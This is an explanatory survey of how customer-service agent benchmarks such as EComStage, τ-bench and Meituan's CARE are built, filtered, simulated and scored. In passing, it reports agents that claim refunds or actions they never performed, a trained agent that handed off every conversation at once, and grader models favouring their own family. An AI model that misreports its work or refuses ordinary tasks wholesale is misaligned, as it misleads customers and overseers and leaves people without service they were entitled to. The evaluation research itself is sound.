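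These changes protect the company but can remove what made a case hard. For example, the original record of the missing parcel might contain the 48-hour rule and a separate rule for orders from third-party sellers. If the cleaned-up record reads only "the customer should wait before requesting a refund", a model no longer has to compare two times or find out who shipped the order.

The clean-up can also make a test case unfair. EComStage's annotators wrote the reference answers before the clean-up, so an answer may depend on a detail that the tested model never sees. This could be one source of the missing information suspected in the Solution Decision task.

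Laskar and colleagues removed personal information before sending transcripts to outside models, and then replaced the real customers with invented ones. This let them keep the procedures in some detail. One published example, for moving a service appointment, tells the agent to verify the caller's name before revealing anything, never to promise an exact arrival time, and to retry a failing tool at most twice. But the test loses some realism, because an invented caller labelled "vague" or "frustrated" may never misremember an order or contradict herself the way a real one does. A company that builds a test for its own use can avoid much of this trade-off, since it doesn't have to publish its procedures.

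Cleaning up the text also makes the test cases easier. Yu and colleagues removed repeated greetings and merged a customer's consecutive messages into one. A real customer may send "hi", then "it says delivered", then "nothing here", and the agent has to judge when she has finished. The researchers also converted screenshots, which appear in 51.4% of the cases, into text.

Test cases can also lose the length of the original service records. With up to five reference documents attached, three-quarters of the cloud cases exceeded 6,328 tokens. Zhao and colleagues limited the input to 4,096 tokens in their tests, which is enough for short exchanges but not for a long dispute.

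### Writing the reference answers

EComStage's annotators were company employees with e-commerce experience who did the work as part of their regular jobs. They know the platform's practices far better than hired outsiders would, but they may also share their colleagues' habits. If staff routinely refuse a certain kind of refund, annotators may label refusal as the correct answer, whether or not the written policy supports it.

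The guidelines require the same answer for identical inputs, but the paper does not report how often two annotators agreed, so a very high score is hard to interpret. If two experienced employees would choose the same reply in only 90% of Solution Decision cases, the top model's score of 94% would partly reflect a match with one annotator's preferences.

Dialpad's references are procedures with success criteria, and Laskar and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to derive them in stages:

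1. The model read each transcript and listed the steps the worker had taken.
2. A clustering program grouped similar lists into 858 clusters, and the model wrote one representative workflow for each.
3. For up to ten transcripts per cluster, the model predicted which of the company's tools the work required and wrote instructions for the agent.
4. It merged those instructions into one "skill", a description of the workflow, the tools and the limits on what the agent may do.

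Step 3 used at most 8,580 transcripts, about 2.5% of the total. An average cluster contains around 400 calls, so a complication that occurs in 1% of calls will usually be missing from the ten transcripts used. The resulting skill describes the usual procedure well but covers exceptions poorly.

The method also records what workers did, which can differ from what they should have done. A later stage repaired skills that lacked an identity check or allowed an unauthorised disclosure. Those gaps could have arisen because workers skipped a step or because a model missed it, and the repair handles both cases the same way.

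### Filtering and checking

The Dialpad study publishes its numbers at each stage, which makes the losses visible:

| Stage | Number left | Share kept | What decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow clusters | 858 | | Clustering of the extracted steps |
| After automatic validation | 130 | 15% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| After expert review | 80 | 62% | Domain experts |
| Candidate scenarios written from the 80 skills | 1,800 | | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
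| Final benchmark | 500 | 28% | GPT-5.5's success and a rating by Claude Opus 4.5 |

The validating model made by far the largest cut, removing 728 clusters for contradictions, unclear end points or unsupported tool calls. Many of those were probably extraction errors, but others may have been real, untidy work, such as a billing dispute that two departments must settle between them. The experts reviewed only the skills that the model had passed, so they could not restore a good one it had rejected. Having them read a random 50 of the rejects would take little effort and give an estimate of how much was lost.

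The last filter kept only scenarios in which GPT-5.5 could generate a successful conversation. Such a rule is useful because an error in the mock tools or the customer's brief makes every agent fail, so the case measures nothing. But the rule also discards valid scenarios that were too hard for GPT-5.5, which are the ones most likely to separate the strongest agents. The rating instructions add to this problem by marking down a conversation for a missed tool call or a premature disclosure, which are the agent's mistakes, not faults in the scenario.

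Laskar and colleagues do not separate the rejected scenarios that were broken from those that were hard, among the 1,300 they removed. The best model tested passed only 45% of the remaining scenarios on average, so the ones they kept were not easy. A person could work through a sample of the rejected scenarios by hand and put the solvable ones back.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes a statistical correction for a similar loss. Its rewritten questions had to pass a check, and hard questions could fail it more often than easy ones. The correction groups the original questions by difficulty, measured as the average score of several models, and weights the questions that passed so that each difficulty level counts as much as it did in the original set. Dialpad could do the same by running several models on all 1,800 scenarios. The correction fails if no scenario from the hardest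 group remains, because that group then has nothing to weight.

Zhao and colleagues instructed EComStage's filter, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to reject answers that don't fit and any question too vague to have a correct answer. Vague messages are normal in customer service, and the right response is usually to ask a clarifying question, as the RAG-QA prompt itself requires. The filter probably removed some of the cases that would have tested whether agents do this.

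Another filter removed sensitive content, including anything related to law, compliance or security. This could exclude cases in which a customer threatens to sue. The paper does not report how much either filter removed.

Between the two consistency checks, the team translated everything from Chinese into English. Translation preserves facts better than tone. For example, the instructions for Attitude Classification list "hehe" and "smile" among expressions that can cause dissatisfaction, though an English reader may well take both as friendly. The translation prompt included an instruction to keep the original tone, but a platform that serves Chinese customers would still do better to test in Chinese.

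### Whether a filter favours its own model family

Using a model to filter test cases can unintentionally raise that model's score. Suppose models A and B each give the reference answer in 800 of 1,000 candidate cases, and their errors are unrelated. The team uses A as the filter and removes half of the 200 cases where A disagrees with the reference. A now scores 800 out of 900, or 89%, while B stays at about 80%. Models related to A share some of the gain if they tend to make the same errors. If the discarded references were wrong, however, B would probably have disagreed with them too, and its score would also rise.

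The closest experimental evidence comes from models that write tests. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three leading models write texts for translation, then ranked the same three as translators. When a model wrote the texts and a separate program scored the translations, the model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher than on its rivals' texts. When it also graded the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and each model came first on its own benchmark. Most of the languages had little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and each model's writing is most distinctive in such languages. The effect should be weaker for Chinese or English, and weaker still for a model that only filters what people wrote.

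*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models, when used as graders, tended to give higher scores to answers from their own families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, also found this leniency, but it was modest and left the models' ranking largely unchanged.

EComStage's filter seems to have been fairly loose, because the filter model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, still disagreed with the reference answer on 13% of the remaining cases in each of Intent Recognition and Solution Decision. Any advantage from the filter could still decide close rankings. Qwen models have the three highest averages, and the filter model is third, 0.2 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3. Repeating the filtering with another developer's model would show which cases depend on the choice of filter.

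The Dialpad ranking is similarly ambiguous. GPT-5.4, which is related to the model that had to complete every scenario, ranked first of 17, but GPT-5-nano ranked second from last.

### Cases from staff, combined requests and regulations

Three other benchmarks reached their cases by different routes:

| Benchmark | Starting material | Who wrote the tasks | Test cases | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
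| ECom-Bench | Chats, mainly about home products and appliances | Trained service staff | 53 | Meant to follow the business |
| Mix-ECom | 70,000 service conversations | GPT-4o, with human review | 299 | Nearly equal across three groups |
| CXBench | Published regulations | Language models, from 53 rule cards | 120 | 20 for each of six sectors |

For ECom-Bench, Wang and colleagues asked service staff to read real chats, identify the customer's problem, and turn it into a task. Eighteen of the 53 tasks include images, which EComStage's tasks lack. A language model wrote customer personas based on the chats and generated the mock database from company data, and people reviewed the results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the data is "not entirely authentic". Writing tasks by hand allows care with each one but limits their number. With 53 tasks, the result on a single task changes the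 success rate by almost two percentage points.

*Mix-Ecom* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. GPT-4o summarised each conversation and the customer's history into a profile. Delivery requests looked too simple, so the team combined several needs into one task. This makes the test harder than an ordinary customer contact, whereas EComStage's clean-up probably makes its cases easier. Some of Mix-Ecom's rules are still simple. If a parcel shows as delivered, for example, the agent only has to advise the customer to ask family and friends or contact the courier, and has no waiting period to work out.

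GPT-4o also played the assistant while the cases were being made, and checked whether the resulting conversations and records were correct. It still completed fewer of the test tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro when both used the same agent software (43.1% versus 53.5%).

Zhou and colleagues then had five professional service workers from outside the pipeline grade 100 of the finished cases, a check the EComStage and Dialpad papers do not report. The workers rated 86% of the cases as good, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). If the same share holds for all 299 cases, about 42 have some fault, which is enough to change the order of two closely matched agents.

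Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *CXBENCH* from regulations rather than service records. They extracted 55 obligations from rules on banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, then merged duplicates to get 53 rule cards. Each card states the obligation, when it applies, and what in a transcript would show that the agent met it. For example, under one US banking rule, a bank that wants written confirmation of an error reported by phone must tell the customer so and give the address to send it to. Language models then wrote tasks based on the cards.

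This method produces a test case even for a duty that arises once in ten thousand calls. Sampling by frequency would almost never include such a duty. However, the tasks contain no real customer records and don't show how often each duty comes up. Senior software engineers reviewed the cards, but the paper does not present their review as legal validation.

CXBench also shows how much an overall score depends on the mix of sectors. Across seven models, agents left the correct final record in 94.3% of banking runs and 13.6% of healthcare runs. The overall figure of 69.3% averages six sectors of equal size, so it would badly mislead a company that handles only healthcare.

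Equal groups are also common in benchmarks built from real complaints. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) spread 2,500 cases based on public complaints to companies on X over 184 categories. Public posts omit most of the background, so the team reconstructed a plausible sequence of events for each. Their automatic filter passed 87% of 14,373 candidates, while Dialpad's first filter passed 15% of clusters. These rates mostly reflect how strict the filters were and what they examined, so a high rejection rate does not by itself indicate quality.

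### Reweighting a score to the live mix

When a benchmark reports results for each type of request, an operator can recalculate the overall score for its own traffic. Multiply each type's failure rate by its share of live contacts and add up the results. All the figures in this example are invented:

| Request type | Live share | Agent A fails | Agent B fails | Cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
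| Order tracking | 70% | 2% | 4% | $2 |
| Ordinary return | 20% | 6% | 8% | $15 |
| Missing parcel that shows as delivered | 8% | 20% | 10% | $60 |
| Hijacked account | 2% | 40% | 10% | $400 |

Suppose the benchmark has 250 cases of each type. Agent A fails 17% of them, the plain average of its four rates, and agent B fails 8%, so B looks about twice as good. Weighted by the live shares, A's failure rate is 0.70 × 2% + 0.20 × 6% + 0.08 × 20% + 0.02 × 40% = 5.0%, and B's is 5.4%, so A does slightly better. On a benchmark that kept only the two most frequent types, in their live proportions, A would fail 2.9%.

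Counting failures is still not enough to choose between A and B. In 1,000 live contacts, A fails 50 times at a total cost of $4,368, and B fails 54 times at a total cost of $1,576. Hijacked accounts make up only 2% of contacts but 73% of A's cost. The shop should prefer B because its failures cost less overall. The equal mix also favored B, but it could not show this difference in cost.

The equal mix does have one clear advantage: it measures failure rates on rare types more precisely. If the shop had drawn its 1,000 cases in live proportions, only 20 would concern hijacked accounts, and a measured failure rate of 40% would have a 95% interval from about 19% to 61%. With 250 cases, the interval runs from 34% to 46%. It therefore makes sense to include extra cases of rare, costly requests and then weight the results by live proportions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) also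 proposes publishing a score weighted by actual use, and reporting rare cases separately where an average would hide them.

Reweighting cannot restore a type that has no cases in the benchmark. It also assumes that the test cases of each type are as hard as the live ones, which is doubtful if a clean-up has removed the 48-hour rule from every missing-parcel case.

### What to ask a benchmark's authors

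A reader can judge most of these effects if the authors report a few facts about how they made the cases:

- **Where the records came from.** This includes the period, the sampling rule and any limit per customer. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, took at most three questions from any one user in one of its batches. It states plainly that the set "is not a probability sample of production traffic".
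- **How many cases each step removed, and why.** *INSURE-Dial* (2026), built from calls that verify insurance benefits, went from more than 20,000 calls to 50. It lists its exclusions, among them broken-off calls, garbled transcripts, duplicates and unresolved privacy problems, and it applied them without using any model's predictions.
- **Which models wrote, rewrote or filtered the cases.** If one of them or a close relative appears in the ranking, the authors should repeat the filtering with an unrelated model.
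- **What the rejected cases looked like.** A person should have read a random sample and counted how many were sound but difficult.
- **Who wrote the reference answers.** The useful details are how often two annotators agreed, and whether they had information that the tested agent does not get.
- **The share of each request type in the test and in live service.** Scores for each type should come with the number of cases behind them. If the live shares are confidential, an operator can supply its own.
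- **Which correct endings the test still contains.** Some cases should end in a refusal, a question or a handoff. The authors of *ReIn* (2026), who reused part of τ-bench to study recovery from errors, removed every task that required a transfer to a human and simulated unsupported requests separately. A shop that reused only the remaining tasks could not find out whether its agent knows when to hand over.

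## Simulating the customer and the company's systems

A builder can also run a test case as a conversation, with a simulated customer and mock company systems. If the simulated customer is easier to serve than a real one, or the mock systems accept an action the real ones would reject, every agent's score will be too high, and the operator will find out only after release.

### How τ-bench runs a task

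The best-known design, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), simulates the service desks of an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and neither the agent nor the simulated customer can see it directly. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which change records. Each tool is ordinary program code, so the same call on the same records always has the same effect.

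The agent also receives the policy as a document. The tools enforce some of its rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the other rules itself. For example, the airline's booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, even if the customer's membership entitles her to free ones.

In the original version, GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that state who she is, what she wants and what she would settle for. The agent never sees these instructions, and GPT-4 sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. When GPT-4 has nothing more to ask, it writes a stop marker, and a program compares the final records with the expected ones.

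In one shop task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Her instructions are to take whichever option saves more money, but to find out both amounts. A successful agent returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and mentions both $54.04 and $41.64.

The preferences are this detailed because the scoring allows only one correct final state. If the instructions for the missing parcel left out whether the customer accepts the 48-hour wait, she might agree to it in one run and demand a human worker in the next, and the program would mark one of two reasonable endings wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each draft task, read the conversation, and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity left. They then ran every shop task more than 40 times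 with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those it rarely or never completed. As a result, the simulated customer has more definite preferences than many real customers do.

Comparing records also misses some violations. An agent that returns the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it would pass because the final records are correct.

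### Later versions and their scores

The newer versions give the customer more to do and the agent more to read. τ²-bench, which its co-developer Barres dates to June 2025, lets both the customer and the agent act on the simulated world. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart, explains that the customer in τ²-bench's telephone-support tasks has her own tools, so the agent must guide her through steps it cannot take itself. A shop could apply this to the missing parcel by giving the simulated customer a "check with the neighbours" action with a fixed result, instead of telling her in advance that the neighbours don't have it. She would then learn the answer only if the agent got her to check.

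Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, adds a simulated bank with 698 internal documents totaling about 195,000 tokens. To resolve a disputed card payment, the agent may have to find the right policy in these documents, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The documents mention some tools that are missing from the agent's tool list.

At release, the best model completed about 25% of the banking tasks. When Sierra gave models the exact documents each task required, performance rose only to 40%, so most failures had causes other than the search. By May the best score had reached 37.4%, according to Barres. The top three models on the newest leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking*, are Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%, which are too close to rank. The leaderboard is undated and a different organisation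 ran the tests, so part of the rise since May could come from differences in the set-up.

Scores on the older tasks are much higher. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in 2024, while Sierra reported about 85% for text agents with reasoning in its 2026 comparison with voice agents. But the tasks changed in between. τ³-Bench corrected many of them, and according to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults.

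Other extensions vary the simulated customer. τ-trait gives customers different personas and adds telephone and telehealth services. *CAST* (2026) uses it to test trained agents. In *τ-Voice*, the simulated customers speak.

### Meituan's test, built from the branches of the policy

Yao and colleagues wrote their tasks by hand for an invented shop, whereas the Chinese company Meituan generates its test cases from the policy that its live agents follow. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes this test, which Meituan uses to decide whether a new version of its agent is ready for customers. The agent handles food-delivery complaints in seven markets, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong.

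The unit of the test is a decision branch, a point where a fact or action changes what the agent should do. For example, when a customer writes that her order has not arrived, the order record may list the food as on its way or as delivered. The opening message is the same in both cases, so if the policy treats them differently, an agent with one stock answer for missing orders will get at least one of them wrong.

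Whenever the policy changes, a program lists the policy's branches and builds a test case for each. Each case contains the customer's situation, the starting records (with any events due to happen later), the policy and other instructions the agent works under, the branch being tested, and the conditions for passing. All of these must come from the same policy version. If one is missing, the program drops the case instead of filling the gap with a default. It then freezes the set so that every version of the agent is tested on the same cases. The current set has 559 cases.

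No participant receives the whole case. For an order that shows as delivered but never came, the program divides it like this:

| Part of the case | Where it sits | In the disputed delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The simulated company systems | The record lists the order as delivered |
| Visible signal | What each side can see | The lookup returns "delivered" to the agent; the customer learns this only if the agent says so or a card on her screen shows it |
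| Customer's reaction | The user simulator, locked until the signal appears | Once told that the order was delivered, she says that nothing came |
| Agent's decision | The agent, which has no hint of the right answer | Whether it looks up the order before answering, and how it handles the dispute |
| Evidence | The assessment after the run | The lookup, the agent's statements, and any change to the records |

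A run then goes through these steps:

1. The user simulator opens with what the customer knows at the start, for example that her order has not arrived.
2. The agent looks up the order, and the simulated system returns "delivered".
3. The agent tells the customer. This unlocks her reaction, and she replies that she received nothing.
4. The agent deals with the dispute, which is the decision that the case exists to test.
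5. If the conversation has to wait, perhaps for a refund review, a virtual clock moves forward and any scheduled events take place.
6. The run ends when the customer closes the conversation, the agent hands it off, or the agent reaches a limit on the length of the run. Only then does the assessment read the passing conditions.

The locked reaction is a formal limit on the customer's knowledge. At turn *t* the simulator may use

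*K*ₜ = *k*₀ ∪ {*r*ᵢ : signal *s*ᵢ has appeared in what the customer has seen}

where *k*₀ is what she knew at the start and each reaction *r*ᵢ is tied to a signal *s*ᵢ. Without the limit, a simulator that had read the whole case might open with "the app shows my order as delivered, but I never got it". An agent that never looks anything up would then learn the crucial fact from the customer.

If the agent skips the lookup and replies that the food is on its way, the signal never appears, the customer never disputes the delivery, and the run doesn't reach the branch it was meant to test. Jiang and colleagues still judge what the agent did, including asserting a delivery status that it never checked. They count a branch as covered only if a run reached it, so a long list of planned cases does not by itself show that the test covers the policy.

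The mock records change only when the system executes a valid action or the clock reaches a scheduled event. Telling the customer "I have refunded you" does not change them. The system reports each requested action as executed, rejected under the business rules, or failed for technical reasons, and repeating a refund request does not issue a second refund. All of this is fixed code, so any difference between two runs of a case comes from one of the two language models.

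The agent passes when three conditions hold together:

pass = (all required steps taken) and (no forbidden act) and (correct final state)

Required steps include looking up a fact before stating it and getting the customer's agreement before a transaction. Forbidden acts include promising compensation the policy does not allow and reporting an action that never happened. When the policy permits several routes to the goal, the rule accepts any of them. A case fails if the recorded evidence doesn't establish all three conditions.

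This catches the agent that returned the water bottle without asking. It also penalizes blanket caution. In a training experiment that went wrong, one version handed off every conversation in the first turn and passed only 15.1% of cases. Politeness and language quality do not count towards a pass, and Meituan inspects them separately in the same transcripts.

Testing by branch gives each case the same weight however often customers reach its branch, so an operator has to reweight the pass rate to match its live mix, as in the earlier example of agents A and B. A list of branches can also miss combinations. If the handling of a lost order depends on three yes-or-no facts, there are eight combinations, but a program that compiles a case for each side of each fact may produce only six cases and leave some combinations untested.

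Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely their simulated customers match real ones. One real conversation in their report shows how the two could differ. A customer in Saudi Arabia asked about a dessert order, and the agent kept returning to an older order from another restaurant. She told it that this was the wrong order. The agent agreed, then displayed a card for the same order, and she clicked to confirm it. A simulated customer with a clearly stated goal would probably have refused again. Her click made the agent's error harder to recover from, and a test in which customers never confirm a wrong order will not measure that kind of recovery.

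### Simulated customers compared with people

Two studies replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to read the customer's instructions and play the part. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

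The simulated customers wrote differently. These are the figures for GPT-4o in the customer's role:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach or propose an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The person typed only a name and postcode, had to give a user ID when the lookup failed, and later could not say which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it did not remember the order number. The conversation took eight turns with the person and three with GPT-4o.

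Differences like these can make the agent's work easier, and the success rates are consistent with this. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Its success rate was below 63.6% with four models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following complex instructions, since their conversations did not resemble human ones either.

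To compare simulators, the researchers built an index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores: four for behaviour (style, how the customer gives information, how she clarifies, how she reacts to errors), one for whether the agent succeeds about as often as with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and one for whether the simulator rates the agent as people do. Each behaviour score averages several measures, and each measure compares the simulator's rate *M* with the human rate *H*:

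score = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people compared with one another in the same way scored 92.7. Outside the GPT family, a model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it imitated customers.

A builder should look at the parts of this index before its total. One of the eight measures of style is how often the customer uses a long dash, which probably makes no difference to the agent's task. The score for success rates matters more for a benchmark, and GPT-4o did better on that than on style. Success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across levels of task difficulty, compared with 8.1 between different groups of people. GPT-4o's style score was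 only 31.5, so a simulator can write quite unlike a person and still make the task about as hard for the agent as a person would.

When τ-bench scored a participant's conversation with the agent as a failure, the participant still judged it successful 70.6% of the time. In some of these cases the scoring may have been too strict, and in others the participant may have believed an agent that wrongly reported success.

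*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how much results depend on who the customer is, using only the shop tasks and GPT-4o as the agent. The first experiment changed only the simulator. Over all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same agent's score therefore varied by almost nine points, which is as large as many differences between competing agents. A published score means little without the name of the simulator.

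They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in nearly every group, to complete four tasks each from a set of 18. For participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

| Group | Agent's success rate | Average gap from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| US, White, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, Black, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
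| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The gap is the average absolute difference between the success rates with people and with the simulator across six levels of difficulty. It was widest for speakers of African American English and for Indian participants. Each group had only 40people doing four tasks each, which gives about 27 conversations at each level. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce an average gap of about five points even with a perfect simulator, so the ranking of the groups by gap is less certain than the existence of a gap.

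The difference in success between the two American dialect groups is better established. Across all ages, the success rates were 50.6% and 39.4%, and the difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55, the gap was wider, at 52.1% against 33.4%. The differences between countries were not significant. An operator whose simulator writes only standard, polite English would not detect this gap between dialect groups before release.

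### How far the two studies conflict

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators make tasks easier, while Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators understate agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from how Seshadri's team sorted its tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and measured each task's difficulty by the number of successes. They picked three tasks that the agent had never completed, three that it had completed once, and so on up to five. On the hardest three, the simulated success rate was zero by definition, so any success with people would count as an underestimate by the simulation. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time. Bad luck in the original runs probably explains part of this gap, since a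 task with a true success rate of 30% fails five times in a row about one time in six. On tasks that the agent had completed all five times, the simulation could only overestimate the success rate with people.

The simulator's average is fixed at 50%, because there are three tasks at each level from 0% to 100%. The American average was 45.2%, so the simulator was too optimistic overall. The gap is wider without the hardest level. On the other five levels, the simulator averages 60%, while the published figures imply an average of about 48% with people. That 12-point gap is close to the largest in the study by Zhou and colleagues, which was 14 points.

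In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent's average success rate across all difficulty levels with White speakers of standard English was 50.6%, no lower than with the simulator. Most of Zhou's participants were also White Americans with English as their first language, yet the agent did worse with them than with most simulators. The mix of tasks could explain this difference. Seshadri and colleagues weighted each difficulty level equally, while GPT-4o completes about two-thirds of the full set of shop tasks with a simulated customer, so the full set has a larger share of easy tasks. On easy tasks, a simulator can overstate the agent's success by more.

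Another difference between the two studies is that Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which the participant had not played the part properly, while Seshadri and colleagues report no such filter. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. Some of these failures are realistic, because real customers misunderstand questions too. But a participant who misreads the instruction sheet and asks for the wrong lamp has made a role-playing error that a real customer could not make about her own order. Such errors would lower the success rate with people and make the simulator look more optimistic than it is.

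Whether people really do better than simulators on hard tasks is still unclear. A simulator could make a task look impossible by misreading its instructions the same way every time. Rerunning the 18 tasks with new simulated conversations, while keeping the old difficulty labels, would show how much of the 30.8% was luck.

Each study had people talk to a single agent, so neither shows whether a simulator ranks several agents correctly, which matters most when choosing one. The ranking would stay the same if an easy simulated customer raised every agent's score by 14 points, but it could reverse if the gain went mainly to agents that are bad at drawing out information.

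### Options for a builder

The easiest precaution is to run the same agents with customers played by models from different developers. If agent A beats agent B with all of them, the result does not depend on one model's behavior. Simulators have different strengths. In Zhou's comparison, GPT-5.1 came closest to people in reacting to errors, and GPT-5-mini in asking for clarification. But agreement among simulators cannot rule out a shared fault, and excessive politeness is common. A team that tracks its agent over time should also run both the old and new simulators on at least one version of the agent when it switches. Otherwise, changing the simulator from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 could look like a nine-point improvement in the agent.

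**Builders can limit what the customer knows and offers.** Meituan's locked reactions stop the simulator from revealing what the company's systems contain, but it can still give away everything the customer knew at the start, such as her order number, her address and the fact that the neighbours have nothing. Builders can lock those facts too and release each one only when the agent asks for it. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), in which the tested agent has to build a service agent, restricts a simulated operations manager in a similar way. The manager knows some things that no record contains and answers plainly when asked about them, but never volunteers a related rule.

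A long set of instructions may not enforce such limits, because the simulator can lose track of what it has already said or obtained. Some designs therefore keep a separate record of the customer's progress. *ARGUS* (2026) uses an agenda to direct the simulated customer. It also tests an earlier method that tracks which of the customer's goals have been met and uses this to shape the customer's next message.

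Some simulated customers should be less cooperative, but telling a simulator to be terse, vague or annoyed has unpredictable results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

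Seshadri and colleagues tried a narrower instruction, telling the simulator to use polite expressions at most once or twice in a conversation. It then matched speakers of African American English and participants from India and Kenya four to six points better, and White Americans and Nigerians slightly worse. They also report that 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which they take as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. Chance could explain much of that movement. If a task with a 60% success rate is run five times and then five times again, the two success counts differ about three times in four.

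Giving the simulator a name and a city did no better, improving the match for India by 7.9 points but worsening it for Kenya by 8.6. On this evidence, difficult customers are more useful as a separate stress test than as a correction to the main score. For example, a shop can report that its agent completes 80% of parcel cases with an ordinary simulated customer and 65% with an impatient one, without claiming that either number is the rate with real customers.

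Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full benchmark with simulators and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers every kind of work. The builder then checks whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions hold in the human results. The builder should keep any human conversations used to improve the simulator separate from those used to judge it.

The number of conversations with people needed to check the simulator depends on the size of the error the builder wants to catch. If the builder can run enough simulations to measure their success rate precisely, roughly 90 conversations with people would usually reveal a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8%. A gap of five percentage points would take about 700. These figures assume independent conversations, so a builder who gives each participant several tasks needs somewhat more.

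A company that already serves customers can gather evidence more cheaply from its own transcripts. It can measure how long customers' messages are, how often they thank the agent, how many turns pass before they give an order number, and how often they confirm something wrong, then compare each figure with the simulator's. Unlike participants playing a part, these customers have their own parcels and money at stake. The comparison would be especially valuable for agents that serve merchants, because both studies covered only shoppers and air travellers, and an advertiser who has dealt with the platform for years may write quite differently.

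## Scoring an agent's answers and actions

Suppose the customer with the missing parcel writes again after the 48 hours have passed. She has two recent orders, each for $38, one for the missing lamp and one for a kettle that arrived. The agent looks up both orders, confirms that she wants a refund, and calls the refund tool with the kettle's order number. It then tells her, "I've refunded $38 to your card for the missing lamp." The conversation reads well and she gets the right amount, but the next agent to open the lamp order will find no refund on it and may pay her again.

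Whether this conversation passes depends on the scoring method:

| Method | What it compares | Verdict here | What it misses in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | An answer with a reference, character by character | Passes if the test asks only for the procedure; fails if it asks for the order number | Correct answers in other words |
| Text similarity | The meaning of the reply with that of a reference reply | Passes | Whether the reply is true |
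| Final-state check | The company's records with the expected records | Fails | Anything that leaves the records unchanged, such as a false promise |
| Rule checks on actions | The tool calls with rules such as "look up an order before refunding it" | Passes, unless a rule requires the lamp's order number | Whatever no rule covers |
| LLM judge | The transcript with written criteria | Uncertain; it has to notice the order number in the tool call | Depends on the model and its instructions |

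Exact matching suits answers with one correct form, such as an order number. Some benchmarks use a looser check and accept any reply that contains a required string. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, warn that this can pass a reply that negates the string or lists every possible answer. For example, a search for "refunded" would accept "I have not refunded the lamp".

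EComStage scores its written replies by text similarity, which allows for different wording. The message about the lamp receives full marks under this method, because a correct agent could have written the same sentence.

The final-state check catches the wrong refund because it covers both orders. It also catches false confirmations. Microsoft describes one in which an agent confirms a request about a booking but leaves the booking's special-requests field empty.

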